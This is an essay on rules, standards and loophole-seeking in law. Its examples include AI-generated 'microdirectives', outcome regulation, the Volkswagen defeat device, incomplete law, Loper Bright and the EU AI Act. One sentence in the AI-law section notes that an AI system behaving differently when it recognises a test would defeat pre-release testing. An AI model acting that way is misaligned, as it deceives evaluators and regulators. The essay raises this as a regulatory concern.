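Until 1998, some Montana highways had no numerical speed limit. Drivers only had to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle and the view ahead. That year the state's supreme court overturned a driver's conviction because the statute was too vague. In *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) imagine replacing such a standard with an equation of seventeen variables, including the weather, the driver's reaction times and the density of animals nearby. Drivers could not solve it on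 the road, but their cars could solve it and show them only the resulting speed.

A version with two costs shows the steps. Suppose the legislature wants the limit that minimises the combined cost of travel time and crashes. If the expected cost of crashes rises with the square of speed, each mile costs

*T* / *v* + *k* × *v*²

where *v* is the speed, *T* is the value of an hour of the driver's time, and *k* measures how dangerous the conditions are. The total is lowest when *v*³ = *T* / 2*k*. The legislature sets *T* at $20. From crash records, the system estimates that *k* is 0.0000292 for this car on a dry road, which gives a limit of 70 miles per hour. Then it starts to rain, the system estimates that the danger has doubled, and the number on the dashboard falls to 56. If the police later accuse the driver of speeding, a court need only compare her speed with the number she saw.

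### Which costs disappear

In Kaplow's comparison, either lawmakers, the people who must obey or the courts have to pay to work out what the law requires. Casey and Niblett's *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017), which applies the same idea to private agreements, explains how technology could reduce each cost. Prediction makes detailed terms cheaper to write, communication makes them cheaper to follow, and monitoring makes them cheaper to enforce. In the same way, the driver in the rain can learn what the law requires without a lawyer, and the legislature doesn't have to debate wet roads.

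The system could also produce a command for a rare situation at almost no extra cost, which weakens Kaplow's reason for leaving rare conduct to standards. But predictions need data, and rare situations leave few records. A factory that uses an unusual solvent might receive a very precise command based on hardly any evidence. Frequency would therefore still matter, because it would affect the accuracy of the commands.

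Courts would still have to settle disputes about facts, such as whether a sensor misread the brakes. Lawmakers would also have to choose the goal exactly, including the value of an hour, which they don't have to agree on when they require a "reasonable" speed. If they valued an hour at $10 instead of $20, the limit on a dry road would fall from 70 to 56, as much as it falls in the rain.

### Early versions

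The closest working examples in the 2017 paper come from American car insurers, which had been offering devices that record how far, how fast and when a customer drives, and how she brakes. The driver and insurer agree on a method for setting the price of her insurance, and a machine then adjusts it automatically using the recorded information. But these programs changed only future prices, let customers opt out, and did not give drivers instructions on the road. Casey and Niblett accepted that no contract yet had all its terms generated automatically.

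Smart traffic lights are a nearer equivalent in public law. They collect data on traffic and turn it into a command that any driver understands, though everyone in the same lane gets the same light. Tax software is a more distant equivalent. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, describes how TurboTax translates American tax law into a series of questions, which works very well for people with simple returns. However, TurboTax's answers depend on what the taxpayer types in and don't bind the tax authority.

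Casey and Niblett expected public law to change more slowly than contracts, because people distrust constant monitoring by the government. They also acknowledged "well-grounded skepticism" about whether legislatures could regulate successfully in this way.

### Changing the facts

Any system that adjusts its commands to people's circumstances gives them a reason to change or misrepresent those circumstances. Barry and colleagues explore this with an imaginary "Medical Machine" that decides which treatments patients on Medicare, America's public insurance for older people, may receive. If the machine gives kidneys first to patients likely to live longest, a patient may conceal that diabetes runs in her family. A patient who wants opioids can exaggerate pain that no test can measure.

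People can also send false signals through their behaviour. If Uber charged riders according to what they were willing to pay, a rider could repeatedly check and decline the fare on her usual route to seem more sensitive to price than she was.

People who really change their condition are harder to deal with. Barry and colleagues describe Bob, who needs a liver transplant and drinks a bottle of champagne to make his liver worse and move up the queue. He is sicker, and everyone he overtakes waits longer. A crude first-come, first-served rule would have given him no reason to drink. The precise system works as intended only if nobody under it gains by changing their behaviour, a property economists call incentive compatibility.

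A driver could get her limit of 70 back in the rain by tampering with her car so that it reports half the true danger, but that is evasion, and an inspector could catch it. A company looking for loopholes would prefer to make a cheap but genuine change. If a system taxes payments to a foreign subsidiary less heavily when the subsidiary has employees, an office and local customers, the company can look for the smallest office and the fewest employees that produce the lower rate. A system with seventeen variables gives the company seventeen things to adjust, and many more combinations. Actors searching for loopholes would exploit the same fine detail that makes microdirectives fit honest people well.

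### Testing plans on the government's own system

Casey and Niblett see an advantage in letting parties to a self-driving contract find out what the system would require in any hypothetical situation. In public law, this would give honest companies much clearer notice than a standard does, but it would also make searching for loopholes far cheaper. In the earlier example, a machine could generate a candidate plan for $10, but an expert then had to check it. If the government's system gave free and binding answers, a plan that saved $10 million would be worth looking for even if only one candidate in a million worked. The company would also face no risk of losing in court, because the government would already have approved the plan.

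The authority could limit the number of queries, charge for them or keep a record of them. The record would be useful because it would contain plans that companies were considering but had not yet used. But a company might submit a modest number of ordinary-looking queries, train its own model to imitate the answers, and then use that model to search for loopholes in private.

Some of the approved plans would work because the goal in the system differed from what lawmakers wanted, as happened in the SocioHack simulations. Pasquale describes a real case in which code had replaced legal interpretation. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on computer code and had raised about $160 million in a digital currency. Investors who disagreed with the fund's choices could withdraw their money. In 2016, an attacker noticed that the code sent the money before it checked the amount. The attacker used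 a program that kept requesting the same money before the check, and took more than $50 million.

Some people argued that the attacker should keep the money, since the code allowed every step. But Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the network the fund ran on, and others changed the network's records so that investors could recover their funds. They had time only because the code delayed the attacker's withdrawal by 27 days. The DAO was not a microdirective, because it had fixed code and no predictive system. But it had the same weakness, since nobody inside the system had authority to decide that a permitted transaction defeated the fund's purpose. Pasquale concludes that people had to govern even this heavily automated arrangement.

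Lawmakers might reduce the gap by giving the system more than a formula. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), a paper on directing AI systems, argues that rules are too brittle to specify these systems' goals, and that the systems could learn legal standards from the many judicial opinions that apply them. This would probably help with familiar cases, but an actor searching for loopholes would look for unfamiliar ones, where the opinions offer the least guidance.

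### A system that updates at once

Supporters of microdirectives can reply that the system would learn from each trick and close the gap immediately. If a machine closed the earlier $10 million plan after one day instead of three months, the plan would save about $13,700, less than most companies would spend on setting it up. The system could also detect patterns that a tax inspector reading one company's return might miss, such as 50 companies hiring exactly the number of employees that lowers the tax rate.

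This is a strong reply, and it would defeat many of the schemes in earlier sections. Few people would have bothered with 364-day credit lines if the threshold had moved the next day. But the reply depends on several conditions that are hard to meet, particularly in tax.

The system must first recognise that something has gone wrong. A scheme that exploits a badly stated goal looks like a success by that goal, so the system needs another measure. On the roads it can use crashes, because drivers with tampered sensors will crash more often than the system predicts. A fall in tax revenue is harder to interpret, because companies may be abusing a relief or making the investments it was supposed to encourage.

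The system would also need data linking companies, lenders and foreign subsidiaries, and a regulator with the power to act on the data. Barry and colleagues expect privacy rules, limited legal authority and fear of political backlash to restrict what regulators can do. In 2014, for example, an American appeals court held that the IRS had no authority to regulate people who prepare tax returns.

Issuing commands quickly is less useful against a plan that pays off at once. To stop Liberty Global's tax plan, a system would have had to connect the steps before the final sale. Otherwise, the government would have had to take back the tax saving afterwards, which would amount to retrospective law.

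Rapid updating also conflicts with the certainty that makes microdirectives attractive. Casey and Niblett compare the answers in a self-driving contract to sealed envelopes, each opened only if a particular situation occurs. If the system keeps learning, the contents of the envelopes change. They respond that the outcome is still predetermined if what the system has learned counts as part of the situation. Even if that is true, a company deciding whether to build a factory cannot know what the system will learn next year. The government could honour commands it had already given and apply updates only to new ones, but this would protect anyone who had already found a loophole as well as the company.

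Some supporters have suggested a different compromise for areas such as tax, in which the government would fix the system's content in advance but reveal each command only after the taxpayer had acted. Officials could not change the answer to suit themselves, and companies could not test plans on the system. But taxpayers would face the same uncertainty as under a standard, and the best-equipped companies would again try to predict the answers.

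### Reasons, goals and control

Even a system that nobody could game might be a bad way to make law. Pasquale argues that legal decisions need reasons, expressed in language by a person who is responsible for them. His example is a fine that a red-light camera imposes and a computer takes from the motorist's bank account, with no appeal. The process removes individual bias, but it also leaves nobody responsible for the fine. Eponymous Pickle's *Complying with Microdirectives* (2023), a short blog post, describes a more extreme future in which nobody can explain the commands and prosecutors use disobedience as evidence.

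Defenders of automation answer that human judges' decisions are hard to explain too, and that their written opinions may only justify decisions they reached for other reasons. They would rather have the public inspect the system's goal, data and results. Such audits could reveal a bias that no single judgment would show, but they would not help a company that believes the system has misunderstood its case. When Liberty Global lost, it could read the majority's reasons and the dissent, and ask the court's other judges to reconsider. If companies could appeal a machine's commands in a similar way, a court applying a standard would make the final decision, and the companies with the best lawyers and forecasts would probably appeal most.

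Pasquale accepts some legal software. He thinks a chatbot can sensibly issue fishing licences, and he wants tools that help lawyers rather than replace them. But he considers the flexibility that makes law hard to automate one of its strengths. In 1947, the US Supreme Court accepted that agencies must develop some standards case by case because they cannot foresee every problem. Pasquale expects this freedom to defeat predictive models.

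Another objection is that data can't determine a law's goals. Better data can show how a higher speed limit affects crashes, but not how much a shorter journey is worth or whether people with newer cars and better brakes should be allowed to drive faster than poorer people. Casey and Niblett agree that people must choose the values. Eidenmueller (2021), in *Why Personalized Law?*, doubts the approach more deeply because he thinks it relies on welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters, which he considers a highly problematic social philosophy. He would give personalised law a limited role and have the state concentrate on controlling personalisation by powerful private companies.

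Legislators who can't agree on a goal could instead have the system predict what judges would do. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* describes an app that would estimate the speed a court would consider reasonable. This would avoid the argument over what an hour is worth but, like Alarie's legal singularity, it would build the mistakes in past judgments into the law.

Whoever controls the system would have great influence over the law. In their work on contracts, Casey and Niblett treat choosing and supervising the software's provider as the central legal problem. A private firm that supplied a tax system and also advised taxpayers would have a conflict of interest, because it would know better than anyone where the system made mistakes. A government that built its own system would avoid that conflict, but an official could then change the law without a vote. In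 the speed example, lowering the value of an hour from $20 to $10 would reduce every driver's limit by about a fifth, and the statute would need amending only if it specified the value of an hour.

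## Regulating outcomes instead of conduct

A microdirective still specifies what a company must do, so the company can look for a way to obey it that defeats its purpose. Outcome-based regulation sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, to reduce mercury in a river, a government could regulate outcomes by forbidding each factory to release more than 10 kilograms of mercury a year, instead of ordering every factory to install a particular filter.

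*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes another method, a duty to plan. The government makes the factory study how it uses mercury and write a plan for using less, and may also make it follow the plan. Liability for harm leaves the factory freer still, since it may release as much mercury as it likes but must pay for the damage.

### Results and relabelling

The borrower that renamed its interest a "facility fee" changed how the law classified the payment without changing the payment itself. A factory can't meet a mercury limit by renaming its waste, because the amount of mercury stays the same. It has to remove mercury or falsify the measurement. Better software would help it find a cheaper way to remove mercury, which is what lawmakers want it to look for.

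Regulating outcomes works less well when the result is a legal category. A company's taxable profit depends on thousands of provisions, so even a tax rule that sets a result, such as the global minimum tax, leaves room to argue over the amount. Physical results need definitions too. Suppose the law limits mercury to 10 milligrams per litre of waste water, and a factory's waste water contains 20. The factory can meet the limit by adding an equal volume of clean water, but it still releases just as much mercury. An annual limit in kilograms would stop this, but the owner might then split the factory into two companies, each with its own limit.

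Companies can also game a result that everyone measures correctly. Under a United Nations carbon-credit programme, factories that made a refrigerant earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product and very strong greenhouse gas. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories produced more of it when they could earn credits than when they could not. The programme rewarded reductions from a starting point the factories could raise. A fixed limit on their total emissions would have given them no reason to produce more HFC-23. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

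### When the government can regulate a result

A rule on results works only if the government can measure the result, trace it to one company, learn of it in time to act, and make the company pay.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the government can regulate a result directly if it is easy to measure. If companies are alike and their technology changes slowly, the government can prescribe the means, because the same equipment, such as a filter, will suit them all. They think the case for requiring companies to plan is strongest when neither condition holds, since companies usually know their own operations better than officials do.

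If ten factories share a river and inspectors test only the water downstream, the inspectors can't tell which factories released the mercury, and each owner can blame the other nine.

The ability to pay matters most for liability. Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that does $500 million of harm. A safety system that costs $2 million a year and prevents the accident is worth having, because the expected harm is $5 million a year. But if the company owns only $50 million, its own expected loss is $500,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to buy the system. A larger company could limit its losses in the same way by putting the plant in a subsidiary with few assets, which is often lawful.

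### Volkswagen's defeat device

American law limits new cars' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a pattern of speeds that manufacturers knew in advance. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, some Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars had software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

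EPA's September 2015 notice of violation listed the signals that showed a car was being tested: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody steers, so it is easy to distinguish from a car on a road.

The laboratory test could not reveal Volkswagen's software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions on the road. EPA and California's air regulator then uncovered the software. The first affected cars were from the 2009 model year, so the software had gone unnoticed for about five years.

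Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the judgment against Volkswagen at $14.7 billion, mostly for buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. In 2017, the company also pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty. Coglianese and Nash compare the case with one from 1998, in which makers of heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million for failing to reduce emissions as the law required.

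Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* concludes that regulating performance works only when somebody can verify it. A week after its notice, EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks designed to find defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). Unannounced checks are a good remedy because the same software ran in hundreds of thousands of cars, so a road test of a few could expose it. They also keep one advantage of a vague standard, because a cheating company does not know when or how the regulator will measure its cars. They avoid the main drawback of such a standard because an honest company still knows the limit.

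Volkswagen concealed what its cars did, so this was evasion. A lawful equivalent would be an engine tuned to run cleanly at the speeds and temperatures of the test, with no code to detect the test. Software that searched millions of engine settings for good test results and low fuel consumption would probably find such a design by itself, since dirty exhaust outside the test would not count against it. American law therefore backs the emissions limit with a ban on devices that weaken emissions controls in normal driving, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

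Companies can dispute the scope of such exceptions. In Europe, Volkswagen repaired some of its cars with new software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. The German regulator approved the software, and the company said the temperature range protected the engine. Regulators had a numerical emissions limit to enforce, but a court still had to decide whether the software was legal. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that it was also a defeat device, and that engine protection could not justify one that would operate for most of the year.

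### A result that regulators could measure

The American programme against acid rain, which Congress created in 1990, was more successful. The EPA issued a limited number of allowances each year, and each allowed a power plant to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. Plants could buy and sell allowances, but at the end of the year each plant had to hand in one for every ton it had emitted.

Suppose two plants must each cut 1,000 tons, at a cost of $200 a ton for the first and $800 for the second. Without trading, they spend $1 million in total. If the first cuts 2,000 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second, the same reduction costs $400,000. The plants have a strong incentive to search for the cheapest way to comply, and their search doesn't change the total reduction.

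Emissions from these plants fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 8.9 million in 2007, below the limit Congress had set for 2010. Part of the fall came from lower rail freight rates, which had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper.

Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator still has to measure emissions to know whether a company holds enough allowances. This is unusually easy at power plants, which have a limited number of large, fixed chimneys, and the law required monitors that measured the exhaust continuously. A plant with too few allowances paid $2,000 for each ton it was short, adjusted for inflation, when allowances in the 1990s usually cost about a tenth of that or less. It also had to make up the missing allowances, so openly falling short always cost more than buying enough allowances.

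A limit on total emissions can still leave some places worse off. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, notes the risk of "hot spots" when regulators judge results over a whole area. People who live beside a plant that buys allowances may breathe dirtier air than they would under a limit for each plant.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with general goals. According to May, builders could use any method that met the goals, and either the local council or a private firm certified the building. The act did not require inspections during construction. Developers could build where the council was lenient, and then choose between that council and a private certifier. All of this was lawful, and May describes the result as a race to the bottom in approval standards.

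In the 1990s, builders put up many Mediterranean-style homes with flush plaster walls and little or no roof overhang. Rain got behind the cladding and could not drain away, so the timber frames rotted. From 1995, the country's timber standard allowed builders to use untreated pine, which decays faster.

A government agency asked Hunn, Bond and Kernohan to investigate, and they published their findings in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (2002). They saw frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction. The official guidance contained much less detail on keeping water out than on structural strength, and they recommended explaining terms such as "adequate" to inspectors. In Kaplow's sense, the code had become a standard. But few people could apply it, because the damage was inside the walls and owners worried about the value of their homes.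 Most lawsuits seemed to end in settlements, many confidential, which kept evidence from regulators much as car makers' settlements with dealers kept it from other dealers.

Estimates of the cost rose sharply. Hunn and colleagues suggested NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million for apartments built over a decade, assuming that half of those with the suspect cladding needed repairs at $20,000 each. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) cites a 2009 estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings. According to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, an expert panel put the total at almost NZ$23 billion for 89,000 homes, and the average cost of new cladding at $300,000 a home. The official cost report called the 89,000 figure "the extreme view".

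Builders, architects and councils were all liable, but many of the builders' companies no longer existed. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) explains that councils therefore bore most of the cost until the government began to subsidise repairs. Owners also have only ten years to sue. Mosley argues that this limit rewards cladding that lasts ten years. He describes 61 Auckland townhouses, built around 2000, whose defects came to light in 2024, when it was too late to sue. The price of a unit fell from $850,000 to about $420,000, a loss of some $26 million across the complex.

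May doubts that regulating results was the main cause of the problem, because similar leaks appeared in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver stopped most use of one suspect cladding system in 1996, while New Zealand let the problem grow for years. Hunn and colleagues also found that large firms using standard designs had mostly avoided leaks. They recommended keeping the goals but adding more detailed approved methods that builders could safely follow. A new act in 2004 moved in that direction.

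The economist Brent Layton questioned whether the reform did any net harm. Zuccollo and Hensen report that he estimated the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values, which a productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year from the freer rules would have offset. Even if the country gained overall, the owners of rotten homes were not the people who gained from cheaper building. Zuccollo and Hensen accept that such a law is unlikely to last if it cannot avoid or share large losses that fall on a few people.

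### Rare and irreversible harms

Leaks took years to appear, but regulators could learn from thousands of them. Regulators of rare disasters may see no result until a disaster happens. Suppose a careful chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. Over ten years, the careful plant has about a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one has about a 90 per cent chance. A regulator who looked only at accidents could hardly tell them apart. When an accident happens, compensation cannot bring back the people it killed, and the damage may be many times what the company owns.

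Regulators can measure warning signs instead. May describes how American nuclear regulators began to track events such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and failures of safety systems. These events are more frequent than meltdowns but easier to game. An operator whose rating falls with every unplanned shutdown has a reason to hesitate before shutting down. In a survey about the new approach, 60 per cent of the agency staff who responded thought it would reduce safety margins.

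Duties to plan are the other common answer. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators required companies that handled dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write safety procedures and audit their compliance every three years. Coglianese and Lazer model what such a duty changes. A company makes a plan when

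*E* + *P*₁ > *C*

and carries it out when

*M* + *P*₂ > 0

where *C* is the cost of planning, *M* is the company's own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and *E* is what it expects *M* to be before it plans. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the expected penalties for not planning and for ignoring the plan.

Suppose planning costs a company $100,000 and the company expects to gain $60,000 from the result. It will plan if the expected penalty for not planning exceeds $40,000. If it then discovers a cheap way to save chemicals, it will adopt it without the threat of a further penalty. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this by requiring companies to write plans but not to carry them out, and about 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of their projects. But if the company discovers that it needs a $5 million safety system with no benefit to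 itself, it will install the system only if the expected penalty for ignoring the plan exceeds $5 million. It may therefore avoid looking for the hazard, or leave it out of the plan.

This is a serious weakness against an actor who looks for every loophole, because AI can write a thorough hazard analysis as easily as a business purpose memorandum, and the regulator has to work out whether anyone at the plant follows it. American meat processors write their own safety plans, but the government also tests samples of their meat for salmonella, which partly solves the problem. Even so, one ConAgra plant had repeated problems for about 18 months before the company recalled 19 million pounds of beef in 2002.

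Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are probably not reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. For harms that nobody could reverse or pay for, a duty to plan is better than waiting for the harm to happen, but a government may prefer to require a licence before the activity starts.

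### Duties in AI law

Recent AI laws mostly require planning. In 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, that penalty would not by itself persuade a developer to adopt a safeguard that cost $20 million, although the risk of bad publicity or a lawsuit might. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to liability for results. It would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model if a developer's violation caused death, injury or damage.

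The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which is again a duty to plan. It comes closer to regulating results by requiring high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". That phrase is as open as the goals in New Zealand's building code, so its effect depends heavily on the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and on who checks the systems in use. Testing before release may not be enough, because an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test would defeat the test as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody had designed it to do so.

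## Who may fill the gaps in incomplete law

Somebody has to decide what a law means when it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", or what to do about an act missing from its list of forbidden acts. *Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) argues that no legislature can write a general law that settles every future case, so each legal system must choose who will settle the rest.

Katharina Pistor, a legal scholar, and Chenggang Xu, an economist, call a law incomplete if it leaves out some harmful acts or describes them ambiguously. German criminal law had such a gap in the late nineteenth century, when people began to connect their homes to power lines without paying. The supreme court acquitted them, because theft meant taking a thing and the judges did not think electricity was a thing. The legislature had to create a new offence in 1900. American courts asked instead whether a person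 could appropriate electricity, and extended the old offence to cover it. The American judges used what Pistor and Xu call "residual lawmaking power", the power to interpret existing law, adapt it and extend it to new cases.

### Courts wait, regulators can act first

A legislature can close a gap for everyone, but it usually takes years. A court can close one only when somebody brings a case, typically after the harm has happened. Judges can't go looking for cases without losing their neutrality, and victims may not sue if they doubt that the law covers what happened to them. *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (Pistor and Xu, 2002) explains that courts may therefore fail to deter harmful acts, and proposes regulators as a possible remedy.

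A regulator can watch a market, investigate on its own initiative, stop a transaction and change its rules in response to what it learns. Pistor and Xu compare this with the police, who may stop a car that is breaking no traffic rule if it moves as if the driver is drunk, though a court still decides whether to convict.

Regulators are expensive and sometimes forbid useful conduct, so Pistor and Xu would give them residual lawmaking power only on two conditions. Officials must be able to describe the harmful conduct well enough to write standard requirements, and the expected harm must be large and fall on many people. Company directors' duties to shareholders meet neither condition, because directors can betray shareholders in countless ways and the losses mostly stay within one company. Courts can handle those cases. Medicines, nuclear power and aviation are better subjects for a regulator.

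Cases are hardest when the harm could be large but nobody can yet say which actions will cause it. Pistor and Xu suggest letting a regulator extend its control as evidence appears. Their example is the US Securities Act of 1933, which lets the regulator make whatever rules are necessary to carry out the law.

### A century of misleading prospectuses

Pistor and Xu's main example is the sale of shares to the public in England. From 1844, a company that sold shares had to publish a prospectus, but the law didn't say what it should contain. In an 1867 case, a company had not told investors about a contract that gave it a huge liability. The court accepted that omitting an important fact could mislead investors, but held nobody liable because no statute required companies to disclose contracts. Parliament then required each prospectus to list the company's contracts by date and party, but a company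 could comply without telling investors what any contract said.

In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), a prospectus claimed that a tramway company could use steam power, although the authorities had approved this for only part of the track. The company failed, and its shareholders sued the directors. The House of Lords agreed that the claim was false but cleared the directors because they had honestly believed it. One judge suggested that Parliament might want to require more than honest belief. The next year, Parliament made directors liable for untrue statements unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

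Courts had also held in 1873 that a prospectus was meant only for the first buyers of the shares, so people who bought later on the market generally couldn't sue over it, which promoters could exploit. A father and son sold shares in a Transvaal gold mine with a prospectus that exaggerated its yield. A few weeks later, the son got a newspaper to report a rich discovery, and an investor who had kept the prospectus bought shares on the market. The judges let the investor recover his loss because the prospectus and the article were parts of one fraud. No court accepted until 1996 that companies commonly use a prospectus to attract later buyers too.

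Each decision left new questions open, and investors went on losing money while they waited for answers, though Pistor and Xu do not think the judges decided these cases badly. The London Stock Exchange gradually took on the work of a regulator. By the end of the nineteenth century, it asked companies for more information than the law required. After a wave of share frauds in the 1930s, it tightened its requirements and checked what companies submitted. It began to require details of directors' pay in 1954 and half-yearly reports in 1965, while the statute hardly changed after 1948. The exchange also required any information investors needed to make an informed judgment, so a company could not get its shares listed just by completing a checklist. A state agency took over listing under an act of 2000.

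The United States created a regulator with broad powers in 1934. Germany's upper house of parliament kept the power to write the rules on listing shares, and the country had no federal securities regulator until 1994. Pistor and Xu argue that this held back the German stock market. That is plausible, but three countries are too few to separate the effects of regulators from those of wars, banks and politics. The London exchange acted partly because it feared the government would step in, so its record doesn't show how a regulator behaves without that threat.

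### What a searching actor changes

Pistor and Xu don't put their two conditions into a formula, but a simple one shows how a searching actor affects them. Handing power to a regulator is worthwhile when

*s* × *n* × *h* × (*t*₁ − *t*₂) > *K*

where *n* is the number of new harmful schemes each year, *h* is the harm each does per month, and *s* is the share of schemes that the regulator can recognise and describe. Courts take *t*₁ months to stop a scheme, the regulator takes *t*₂ months, and *K* is the yearly cost of the regulator, including the burden on honest companies.

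Suppose each scheme costs the public $1 million a month, and courts take 36 months to stop one while the regulator takes 6. The regulator saves $30 million on every scheme it recognises. If the regulator costs $90 million a year, it isn't worth having when there are only two schemes a year, even if it recognises both. With 20 schemes a year, it is worth having as long as it recognises more than 15 per cent of them.

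AI would probably increase the number of schemes, which strengthens the case for a regulator. But it could also reduce the share of schemes the regulator can describe. The London exchange learned what to ask for because fraudulent promoters kept using similar tricks. If software designs a different scheme for each company, a rule based on last year's schemes may not cover this year's. In the example, if the regulator recognised only one scheme in ten, it would save $60 million a year and cost $90 million.

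Powers that a regulator can use without knowing what the next scheme will look like therefore become more valuable. Examples are the power to demand information and the power to halt a transaction during an investigation. But a general power to halt suspicious transactions is a vague standard, which an official applies before any judge has heard the company's side. AI could also help the regulator recognise a larger share of schemes by finding suspicious patterns.

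### American courts after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, gave American agencies considerable power to fill gaps in ambiguous statutes. A court had to accept an agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have chosen another. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers, according to ELR's case summary, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The majority held that even an ambiguous statute has one best reading, which judges must find for themselves. They may respect the agency's view but may not defer to it just because the statute is ambiguous.

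Suppose a statute has three permissible readings, and only one covers a new scheme. Under *Chevron*, the agency could adopt that reading, sometimes even after a court had preferred a different one. If a court now decides that one of the other readings is best, the statute won't cover the scheme until Congress amends it. In Pistor and Xu's terms, the agency can still investigate and sue, but much of the residual lawmaking power has moved to judges, who must wait for a case. A company that litigates often may also be able to choose which case reaches the judges first.

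The majority saw an advantage in this, because *Chevron* had let agencies change their readings and unsettle people who relied on the old ones. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and the Court said that judges "must respect the delegation" if it is constitutional (quoted in Harvard EELP 2024, a summary by the university's environmental and energy law programme). The Securities Act's grant of power to make necessary rules is an obvious candidate for such a delegation. The decision therefore matters most where Congress left a gap without saying who should fill it, which is also where an actor looking for loopholes would search.

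The ruling's effects so far seem smaller than many people expected. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, a June 2026 study by the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, covers the first 14 months. It describes an emerging consensus that the ruling has changed judges' rhetoric more than their results. It also finds that courts have no settled method. Before they look for the best reading, they usually ask whether an earlier court already approved the agency's reading under *Chevron*, because the Supreme Court left those rulings in force. *A Look At Loper Bright's Uneven Effect On Immigration Law* (Alicea, 2026) describes varied results in immigration law too.

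Agencies have also continued to change their readings of statutes. In 2023, the Department of Energy set efficiency standards that many traditional gas furnaces could not meet, based on its own reading of a 1970s statute. An appeals court upheld the standards in November 2025. The following April, the government told the Supreme Court that the department had misread the statute, and in June the Court sent the case back. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* explains that courts had almost never tested the department's readings, because the department offered companies discounts to settle. Stevenson reports in *Trump bets Chevron’s fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (2026) that the Trump administration is also relying on *Chevron*'s end to rewrite wildlife protections, a strategy that could fail if courts disagree. *Loper Bright*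 therefore helps companies that want to stop a new rule, and also agencies that want to discard an old one by arguing that it was never lawful.

### The European compute threshold

The EU's AI Act specifies who may fill one of its gaps. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess the risks, test the model for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the rules, developers below the threshold mainly have to document their models and respect copyright. The article cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that training one of Meta's Llama 3 models took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

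The threshold is a precise rule that a developer can stay below. One planning to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the extra duties by cutting its training by a sixth. The German article also objects that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than a wasteful one above it. The legislature foresaw this problem, and the act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a regulation the Commission makes on a subject the legislature has assigned to it. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent, so a developer that cuts its training may still face the extra duties.

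This arrangement fits Pistor and Xu's hardest case, where the harm could be large but officials can't yet describe its causes. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the act can keep up with rapid change because its rules for the most powerful models depend on their capabilities and potential impact. That is a good argument for the power to classify individual models, but a weaker one for the threshold, which measures only how much computing a developer used.

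By late 2026, the Commission did not appear to have changed the threshold. On 2 August it gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers may still dispute how far these powers reach. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), Andrš argues that the act may cover models that a company uses only internally.

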